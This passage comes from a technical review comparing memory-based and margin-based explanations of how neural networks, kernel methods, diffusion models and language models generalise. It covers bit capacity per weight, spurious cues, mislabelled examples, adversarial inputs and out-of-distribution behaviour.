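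Later work found that retrieval explains only part of the gain. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), combining two different internal representations of the context recovers 55% of the gain without any retrieval. An approximate search for neighbours also generalised better than an exact one, which is odd if the benefit comes from finding the right stored case. The memory is also large. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts it at nearly 500 GB for WikiText-103, even for the small version of GPT-2, and proposes training a compact network to imitate the lookup.

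Sources also disagree about which predictions benefit. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that the method predicts rare words better. But Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found no improvement for rare words and a benefit mainly for common ones. The rugby example fits both findings, because the context is rare but "development" is a common word.

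Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested grammar instead. A model passed an item if it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. On subject-verb agreement, adding a memory raised a small model's accuracy from 60% to 76% for sentences made of rare words, but left it at about 90% for those made of common words. Neighbours chosen by word meaning alone mostly did not help, while those with the same grammatical structure did, so the gain depended on a similarity measure that captured the relevant rule.

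Retrieval can also do harm. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added memories to three models with seven or eight billion weights. Perplexity fell on text like that in the memory, but accuracy on most reasoning tasks did not improve. One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked for the number of instruments. The model alone answered 11. The retrieved contexts were unrelated passages followed by a number, often 10, and the combined system answered 10. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure the correct answer was among the neighbours, accuracy on questions that combine facts from two passages rose only from 25% to 50%. These models are weak by current standards, but *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in scientific reasoning, where a lookup memory supplies missing associations for some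 inputs and disrupts correct reasoning on others.

### How many bits a model can store

Most language models have no separate memory and must store facts in their weights. A model's ability to produce a sentence from its training set is poor evidence that it stored the sentence, since it may have worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate the two possibilities by measuring compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, and define

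$$\text{unintended memorisation of } x=\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} .$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. The rest of the information the trained model holds about its data counts as generalisation. If both models can compute $2^{100}$, a training example that states the value adds nothing to the memorised total. Unlike Feldman's measure, this one can be calculated from only the finished model and a reference, but the result depends on the experimenter's choice of reference.

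To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random sequences, where there is nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Cover's limit for a linear classifier is two random labels per weight, which equals two bits per weight.

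At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with one billion weights can store

$$3.6\times10^9\ \text{bits}=4.5\times10^8\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 450 megabytes. That is enough for roughly five million of the random sequences, and slightly under a quarter of the two gigabytes that the weights occupy at 16 bits each. If the model trains on 100 billion tokens, a ratio that current models typically reach or exceed, its capacity averages 0.036 bits per token. This assumes that the ratio measured on small models holds for one 50 times larger than the largest of them. It is also only an average, so the model could still store some passages word for word and nothing specific about the rest.

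On real text, unintended memorisation grew with dataset size until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as the models relied more on patterns that many texts share. Test loss got worse as the dataset approached capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them. On large datasets without duplicates, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalisation could account for all the successful completions.

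They call this change grokking, but it occurs across models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Power and colleagues saw a single network change during training. Song and Ye's results on modular division also show that a model can generalise without first filling its capacity.

### A rule with random exceptions

Farné and colleagues' model makes it possible to calculate how well one learner can store facts and apply a rule. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label is the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ for a fixed hidden vector $w_\star$, which is the rule. With probability $\varepsilon$, a coin toss decides the label, which makes it a fact. The learner does not find out which labels are which. Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

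- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule.
- The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that the learner labels wrongly.

During training, the facts are the same as ordinary label noise, but here forgetting them counts as a failure. A linear classifier that matched the rule exactly would get half the facts wrong, because their labels are set by coin tosses that are independent of the rule.

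Kernel methods have more room. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so only two features of the kernel matter. Apart from a constant, it behaves like

$$K(x,x')\approx a\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}+b\cdot[x=x'],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. If $K(\rho)$ is the kernel as a function of the normalised dot product $\rho$, then $a=K'(0)$ and $b=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0)$. The first term allows examples to share information about the rule. The second gives each example a private coordinate in which to store its label, much like the million weak coordinates in the linear regression example.

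Training also includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. With the square loss, predictions on new inputs depend only on the ratio $(b+\lambda)/a$, so private coordinates and the penalty have the same effect on the rule. Their effects on the facts are opposite, because private coordinates let the learner fit every label and the penalty stops it from doing so. The generalisation error is lowest when

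$$\frac{b+\lambda}{a}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1 .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the right side is about 0.94. A kernel with $b/a=0.94$ needs no penalty, so it recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any of these kernels can. A kernel with a smaller $b$ needs some penalty to reach the same generalisation error, so it fails to recall some facts. If $b$ is larger, the kernel recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately. The errors below come from solving the equations for 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension. The erf and ReLU kernels correspond to very wide networks with random, untrained hidden units of those types.

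| Kernel | $b/a$ | Lowest generalisation error | Facts forgotten at that point | Generalisation error with every fact recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | not possible |
| erf | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% |
| Best ratio | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Large private part | 10 | 22.6% | 0% | 22.6% |

Perfect recall therefore costs little here, at most 1.8 points for the kernels in the table that can achieve it.

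The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. With the ReLU kernel and a suitable penalty, its generalisation error is 20.3%, close to the 20.1% minimum for any method, but it gets some facts wrong. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the machine becomes the maximum-margin classifier in the kernel's space. This classifier recalls every fact and generalises well, though slightly less well than one with a softer margin. Its generalisation error is almost the same as that of the square loss without a penalty. No kernel gives the hinge loss both its lowest generalisation error and perfect recall.

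With the square loss and a fixed share of facts, these learners eventually need four times as many examples to halve their generalisation error, whatever the kernel and penalty. Numerical results suggest the same for the hinge loss. The best possible method for learning the rule alone needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate and still recall the facts.

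Another version used CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was that cats had one label and dogs the other. Automobiles, which made up 20% of the training set, had random labels. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off. The best kernel width for telling new cats from new dogs was not the best when the learner also had to recall every automobile's label.

In a second experiment, they trained convolutional networks on 6,144 of these images, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs made the classifier mislabel many automobiles. Training a two-layer network improved both results but left some conflict between them. With a four-layer network, the last layer that worked best on new cats and dogs still labelled every automobile correctly.

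This is encouraging evidence that learned features can support both tasks, but the test was easier than the mathematical model because the facts were all automobiles and the rule concerned only animals. A network could tell them apart by recognising vehicles, whereas nothing about an input in the mathematical model indicates whether its label is a fact. The frozen layers had also trained on the random labels and could have already sorted the automobiles by label, as Feldman and Zhang's frozen layers had done with odd photographs. Penalising the last layer would then do little to make the network forget. Farné and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting the same tendency when they penalised the weights of the whole network during training.

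### Image generators that would copy at the optimum

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, the network receives images with added noise of strength $\sigma$ and learns to recover the originals by minimising the squared difference between its output and the clean images. This training uses no class labels, so there is no decision boundary from which to measure a margin.

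For a finite training set, the function with the lowest possible training loss has an exact formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, take as their starting point:

$$f(y)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,x_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

This is an average of the training images $x_i$, weighted by their closeness to the noisy image $y$, much like the neighbour vote in Khandelwal and colleagues' language model. Suppose two training images differ by 1 in their squared distance from $y$. The closer one has 1.13 times the weight of the other at $\sigma=2$, and about 270,000 times at $\sigma=0.2$. As the noise decreases, nearly all the weight shifts to the nearest training image, and the process ends with a copy of it. A classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still label new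 inputs well, but a diffusion model can produce new images only if its network falls short of this optimum.

Generative networks stop memorising their training images when they have enough data. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) describe an experiment by Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat, who trained two diffusion models on separate sets of face photographs. With small sets, the two models turned the same starting noise into different training images. With large sets, they turned it into nearly the same new face, although they had no training images in common. They could not have done this if each had been copying its nearest stored image.

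Generative models trained on separate samples can agree closely without having learned everything important. Maillard and Goldt analysed simple linear generators on data with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1+\beta$. Two generators trained on separate samples begin to agree when the number of samples $n$ is comparable to the number of dimensions $d$, but they find the direction with the most variance only when $n/d$ exceeds $1/\beta^2$, which is four samples per dimension for $\beta=0.5$. Just below that threshold, the outputs of two unregularised generators have an average overlap of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though neither has found that direction. In diffusion models trained on faces, a related measure also rose abruptly while agreement rose gradually.

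Zhang and colleagues studied what a denoising network with one hidden layer of ReLU units stores. If there are at least as many units as training images, one solution gives each image its own unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of that image. If there are far fewer units than images, and the images form well-sampled clusters, another solution uses the units to represent the main directions of variation within each cluster. When some images appear many times, a mixed solution stores the duplicates and generalises on the rest. They proved that these solutions are local minima of the training loss, but not that training must find them. In practice, a network trained on five faces stored them, and one trained on 10,000 faces learned general features.

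The difference also appears in large image generators. A memorised image strongly activates a few units, while a new one moderately activates many units. A detector based on this difference caught 96% of memorised images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

The closest thing to a margin in this theory is $\gamma$, which measures how well separated the clusters of training images are. The squared difference between the actual weights and the ideal solution is at most $Ce^{-c\gamma^2/\sigma^2}$, where $C$ and $c$ are constants and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma$ resembles a normalised margin, but training cannot widen it because the separation is a property of the data. The theorem also requires the averages of any two clusters to point more than 90 degrees apart, which is possible for at most $d+1$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, though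 Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour without this condition. A large $\gamma$ does not favour generalisation either, since if every training image is its own cluster, a larger $\gamma$ brings the weights closer to exact copies of the images.

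## What each account predicts for new data

Most of the experiments so far tested models on new examples from the same source as the training set. On these examples, the memory and margin accounts often predict the same answers. The two accounts differ more on inputs that such a test set rarely contains: members of small groups, near-copies of mislabelled examples, deliberately altered inputs, and inputs unlike anything in training.

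### Rare groups and misleading cues

Many datasets contain a cue that usually goes with the label but does not determine it. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but badly on waterbirds shown on land. Researchers therefore report the worst-group error, the highest error for any combination of label and cue.

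The memory account predicts that the model correctly classifies a waterbird on land if it has stored similar examples and its similarity measure does not depend too much on the background. The margin account predicts that the model uses whatever separates the training classes most widely, which may be the background.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain the failure by how little weight a classifier needs to memorise exceptions. In a small illustrative case, there are 100 training examples with labels $\pm1$. Each has a cue of $+5$ or $-5$, whose sign matches the label in 95 of them, and a true feature of $+1$ or $-1$, which always matches. Each also has its own noise vector, which has squared length 1,000 and is perpendicular to everything else. The maximum-margin classifier minimises the sum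 of its squared weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label.

- Using the true feature alone takes a weight of 1, which costs 1.
- Following the cue takes a weight of 0.2, which costs 0.04. The 95 ordinary examples then score 1 and the five exceptions $-1$. Raising an exception's score by 2 through its own noise costs $2^2/1000=0.004$, or 0.02 for all five. The total is 0.06.

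Ignoring both features and memorising all 100 examples requires a squared weight norm of only 0.1. The maximum-margin classifier has a squared norm of about 0.040. In this classifier, the cue contributes 0.62 to an ordinary example's score, the true feature contributes 0.04, and the example's own noise contributes the rest. In a new exception, the cue counts against the correct label, and the noise adds nothing because it was not in the training data. The score is therefore $0.04-0.62=-0.58$, and the classifier gets every new exception wrong. The classifier that uses only the true feature makes no errors, but its margin is a fifth as wide.

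A neighbour rule is also unreliable here. The squared distance from a new positive exception to a stored one is 2,000, compared with 2,004 to an ordinary negative example with the same cue. The single nearest neighbour therefore gives the right answer, but only narrowly, and a vote of the ten nearest gives the wrong one because only two or three stored exceptions are positive.

If each exception counts 19 times, the ten-neighbour vote switches to the right answer. This reweighting does not change the maximum-margin classifier, because its constraints are the same however often an example counts.

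Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with this kind of reweighting on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading cue for blond hair. Their smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images in its worst group and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group test error above 60%, although their average error was lower. So reweighting stopped helping once the networks could fit all the training images, as the margin account predicts.

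Discarding ordinary examples until all groups were the same size worked much better than reweighting. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the CelebA training set had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. In the worked case, discarding would leave five ordinary examples and five exceptions, and the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the cue. A new exception would then score about 0.01 in the right direction, though any overlap between noise vectors could reverse such a small score. Discarding ordinary examples would also help a neighbour vote, so its success is weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts than the failure of reweighting.

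A model can rely mainly on the cue even when it has fewer weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The cue had size 10 and was right 90% of the time, while the true feature had size 1 and was always right. The classifier fitted every training example, but it got only about 30% of new examples right when the cue was wrong. They also prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the true feature if the cue is large enough and wrong on few enough examples.

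Puli and colleagues propose making the margins equal instead of wide. When there are fewer weights than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every example in this problem the same margin is the one that uses just the true feature. One way to encourage equal margins is to add a penalty proportional to $f(x)^2$ to the logistic loss. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. They acknowledge that equal margins are not enough when there are more weights than examples. In the worked case, all 100 examples already have a score of exactly 1, and the classifier still follows the cue.

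The example-specific noise matters as much as the cue. Without it, a classifier can fit the exceptions in the worked case only if the true feature contributes more to the score than the cue does, so a classifier that fits them also gets new exceptions right. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model without such noise, and it followed the cue at first and then moved its boundary to the true feature. With noise, the model memorised the exceptions, which left nothing to push it towards the true feature. Memorising this noise doesn't help on new data because the noise never recurs, whereas memorising a rare example in Feldman's long-tail model helps because other examples of its kind resemble it.

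Bayat and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more influence to examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and estimated label memorisation fell in the small Waterbirds groups. The size of the CelebA gain depends on the baseline. Puli and colleagues' baseline was 72.8%, and they found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay alone can move this figure by more than 20 points.

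Memorised exceptions may occupy a small part of a network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of switching off up to three channels (groups of weights that act as one filter) in a network trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy shifted by up to 12 points in the small groups and by about 2 in the large ones. However, the network had fitted only 48% and 70% of the training images in the two small groups, so it had failed to memorise many of the exceptions.

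A model can also prefer a cue without memorising anything. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on fresh examples at every step. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input is the cue. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first. The ordinary examples then have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, which slows learning before the true feature has grown. Accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of dimensions grows. When exceptions are a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true feature too.

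The same slowdown can help if the exceptions are common enough. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, with the largest number as the cue. When the cue was right half the time, and so carried no information, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the rule. When it was right 90% of the time, 23 of 30 did. They suggest that once the ordinary examples had almost no loss left, the exceptions dominated the gradient and pushed the network to the true rule. In one-layer networks with a single head, the success rate instead fell from 33% to zero. So balancing the groups is not always best, at least on small artificial tasks.

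Cues can also affect actions that test accuracy does not measure. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones with Python. During training, one tag appeared only on the factual questions. When they added this tag to school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, up from 0.9%, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Tags on the mathematical questions had no comparable effect on Python use, probably because the model had made little progress on those questions. A penalty for unnecessary tool calls removed nearly all the extra searches.

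### Inputs near a mislabelled example

Suppose the cue in the worked case is the real rule, the feature of size 1 is absent, and the five exceptions are labelling errors. The maximum-margin classifier barely changes. The cue contributes 0.64 to each score, and the noise in each mislabelled example contributes the 1.64 needed to fit its wrong label. The classifier is now right about every new input with unrelated noise. It fits wrong labels and real exceptions in almost the same way, which keeps labelling errors from affecting its predictions on these inputs but makes it misclassify new examples of real exceptions.

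The wrong labels still affect inputs close to them. Take a query with the same cue as a mislabelled example and let its noise have an overlap of $\rho$ with that example's noise, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Its score in the correct direction is

$$0.64-1.64\,\rho,$$

so the maximum-margin classifier gives the wrong label once $\rho$ exceeds 0.39. The one-neighbour rule is wrong for any $\rho$ above zero, because the mislabelled example is then the closest. It is also wrong for about 5% of inputs with unrelated noise, since it has to choose among equally distant examples. A ten-neighbour vote is nearly always right even at $\rho=1$. Interpolating neighbour schemes, which confine each wrong label to a small region, fall between these two neighbour rules. The memory account therefore makes no single prediction here until someone specifies how the stored examples vote.

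Bayat and colleagues' regression experiment shows how example-specific features can limit the harm from noisy labels. The correct answer depended on one feature, and the training answers included random errors. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the underlying curve and fitted each wrong answer with a narrow spike. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them too much and learned only part of the curve. Without them, it had to bend the curve itself to fit the wrong answers and did badly on new inputs. Benign overfitting requires the same balance, with enough room to absorb the noise but not the signal.

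Belkin and colleagues proved that if some labels are wrong, even an accurate interpolating model can have wrong answers close to every input. They also describe an older interpolating rule whose average error approaches the minimum as data accumulate, although its prediction at any fixed point keeps returning to the wrong answer. A low test error therefore gives little assurance that a model is right about a particular input.

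There is less evidence about individual mislabelled images in deep networks. The closest result is Wyner and colleagues' finding that more rounds of boosting reduced the error near mislabelled examples, but this may not hold for deep networks.

### Small deliberate changes to an input

To change a one-neighbour rule's answer on a training example, someone has to move that example at least half the distance to the nearest example of a different class, in the rule's own measure of distance. Under the margin account, a large margin gives a linear classifier similar protection. In a deep network, however, the normalised margin is relative to the size of the weights and doesn't measure distance to the boundary, so a network with a larger margin can have a boundary closer to the data.

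Suppose two networks, each with one hidden layer of ReLU units, are trained on 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1, with 50 in each class. The first network has one unit per class, whose weights point in the direction of the sum of that class's examples. The second has one unit per example, with a constant term that keeps the unit off until an input's dot product with that example exceeds one half. Both networks give every training example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of exactly 1. With the weights balanced to be as small as possible, the networks compare as follows.

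| | One unit per class | One unit per example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | 28 | 447 |
| Normalised margin | 0.035 | 0.0022 |
| Distance from a training input to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first network's normalised margin is 16 times as large as the second's, but its boundary is five times closer to the examples. Sharing a unit among 50 examples uses less weight but lets small changes to an input add up. In the first network, moving an input by 0.01 towards each of the 50 opposite examples, and by 0.01 away from each example of its own class, brings the score to zero. In the second network, changes of 0.01 are far too small to switch on any other unit.

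The one-neighbour rule has an even larger margin, with a boundary about 0.71 from each example. But the second network is a look-up table and gives a score of zero to any new input perpendicular to the stored ones. A large margin around the training examples is no evidence of accuracy on other inputs.

Belkin and colleagues suggest that label noise is a cause of adversarial examples, which would explain why random changes rarely fool a network but a targeted search easily does. The network with one unit per class shows the same pattern without any wrong labels, because a random change seldom lines up with the few directions that affect the output. Adversarial examples therefore do not by themselves favour either explanation. Training the same network with and without wrong labels and comparing the distances to the boundary would show how much the wrong labels contribute.

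In their survey of the long tail, Li and colleagues argue that memorising unusual examples improves accuracy but makes a model easier to fool. However, when Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in a transformer, its robustness rose by only about as much as its ordinary accuracy. Lyu and Li found that training networks for longer widened the margin and made them more robust on handwritten digits. A wider margin in weight space can therefore improve robustness in practice, but the example above shows that it is not guaranteed to.

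### Inputs unlike the training data

Far from the training data, the two accounts predict different levels of confidence. A neighbour vote can be at most unanimous, however far away the query is, and if similarity fades with distance, the model's score falls almost to zero. A linear score keeps growing, so if the cue in the worked case were 50 instead of 5, its contribution would rise from 0.62 to 6.2, whether or not the label still followed the cue. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling an input likewise doubles every score. On the memory account, accuracy should fall as inputs get farther from the stored examples. On the margin account, the model can extrapolate correctly if its boundary follows the true rule, but will be confidently wrong if it does not.

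Cohen and colleagues compared networks with neighbour rules and linear classifiers applied to the networks' own features. The linear classifiers behaved much like the network whether or not it generalised, which is unsurprising for the last hidden layer because the network's own last step is linear. The neighbour rules agreed closely with the network on new images unless it had overfitted. Agreement with nearest neighbours is therefore a sign that a network has placed new images among stored ones of the right class. But the new images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the result doesn't show what a network does with unfamiliar ones.

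It is also unclear which layer to compare. Cohen and colleagues found that networks that failed to generalise memorised only in their last layers. *FairDropout* (2025) cites later work by Maini and colleagues which suggests that memorisation can occur at any depth. If so, comparing neighbours in one layer can miss examples that the network stored in another.

Language models allow a more direct test, because the training text of some models is public. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, as it worked through problems step by step. They made rarer versions of each task, for example by using less common numbers or asking for arithmetic in base 2.

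| Task | Accuracy, familiar version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 82.0% | 25.6% |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% |

The measure of memorisation is a rank correlation. For each token, it compares the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely candidates with how often each candidate occurred with the same context in the training text. The context can be the words just before the token, earlier parts of the answer or the question. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the correlation for the preceding words was 0.81.

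Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on familiar problems, but lower scores on rare problems. This fits the memory account, in which a model reuses stored patterns that suit familiar inputs but cause errors on unfamiliar ones. The words just before a wrong token were the strongest source for 67% of the wrong tokens in familiar mathematics problems and 47% in rare ones. In faulty steps of mathematics problems, the token with the highest memorisation score was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a random token.

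The correlation does not prove that the model retrieved anything, because a common phrase can be likely when the model has learned a rule that produces it. The rare versions are also often harder as well as less familiar, since base 2 and decimals leave more room for mistakes. Capitalisation went against the pattern, because step-by-step work lowered accuracy on the familiar version. Without step-by-step work, accuracy was 87.5% on familiar titles and 47.8% on the rare version. OLMo 2 is far weaker than current models, so its accuracy figures should not be used to judge what current models can do.

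### Measurements that separate the accounts

| Situation | Memory account predicts | Margin account predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare groups with a misleading cue | Success if similar exceptions are in memory and get enough votes; reweighting helps | Failure if the cue gives the wider margin; reweighting has no effect once everything fits | Large networks failed despite reweighting; smaller, balanced training sets helped |
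| Near a mislabelled example | One neighbour spreads the error; a larger vote contains it | The error affects only inputs that share much of the example's own noise | Interpolating models can contain errors in small regions; few direct tests on deep networks |
| Small deliberate changes | Safe up to about half the distance to the nearest opposite example | Safe if the margin is a distance in input space; no guarantee from a margin in weight space | Tiny changes fool networks; longer training helped on digits |
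| Unlike the training data | Accuracy falls with distance; stored patterns mislead | Confidence grows with distance; accuracy depends on whether the boundary follows the true rule | A language model's wrong steps on rare problems followed common phrases more closely |

The most direct measurement for a given model is to retrain it twice, once without the training examples closest to a query and once without the same number of examples closest to the boundary. The memory account predicts that the first deletion is more likely to change the model's answer to the query, and the margin account predicts that the second is. The two sets must not overlap much, and experimenters should measure distance using the model's own features as well as the raw inputs. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but choosing promising examples can take much less. Li and colleagues' survey reports that the number of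 times a model gets an example right during a single run has a rank correlation of 0.85 with a score that requires many runs.

Reweighting is an easier test to run when the training data contains known exceptions. If giving them more weight still changes the model's answers on new exceptions after it has fitted every training example, the model behaves more like a weighted vote than a maximum-margin classifier. Training has to continue well past that point, because gradient descent approaches the maximum margin slowly and the weights can still affect the answers before it gets close.

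In a third measurement, experimenters plant a few wrong labels, train the model, and then gradually blend new inputs with the mislabelled examples. The point where the answer flips shows how far each wrong label's influence spreads. They can compare this with the predictions of a one-neighbour rule, a larger vote and a linear classifier on the same features. For inputs far from the training set, they can track the raw scores as distance increases. Steady growth would be evidence against any vote whose weights fade with distance, but not against a sum over stored examples that uses a kernel such as the dot product.
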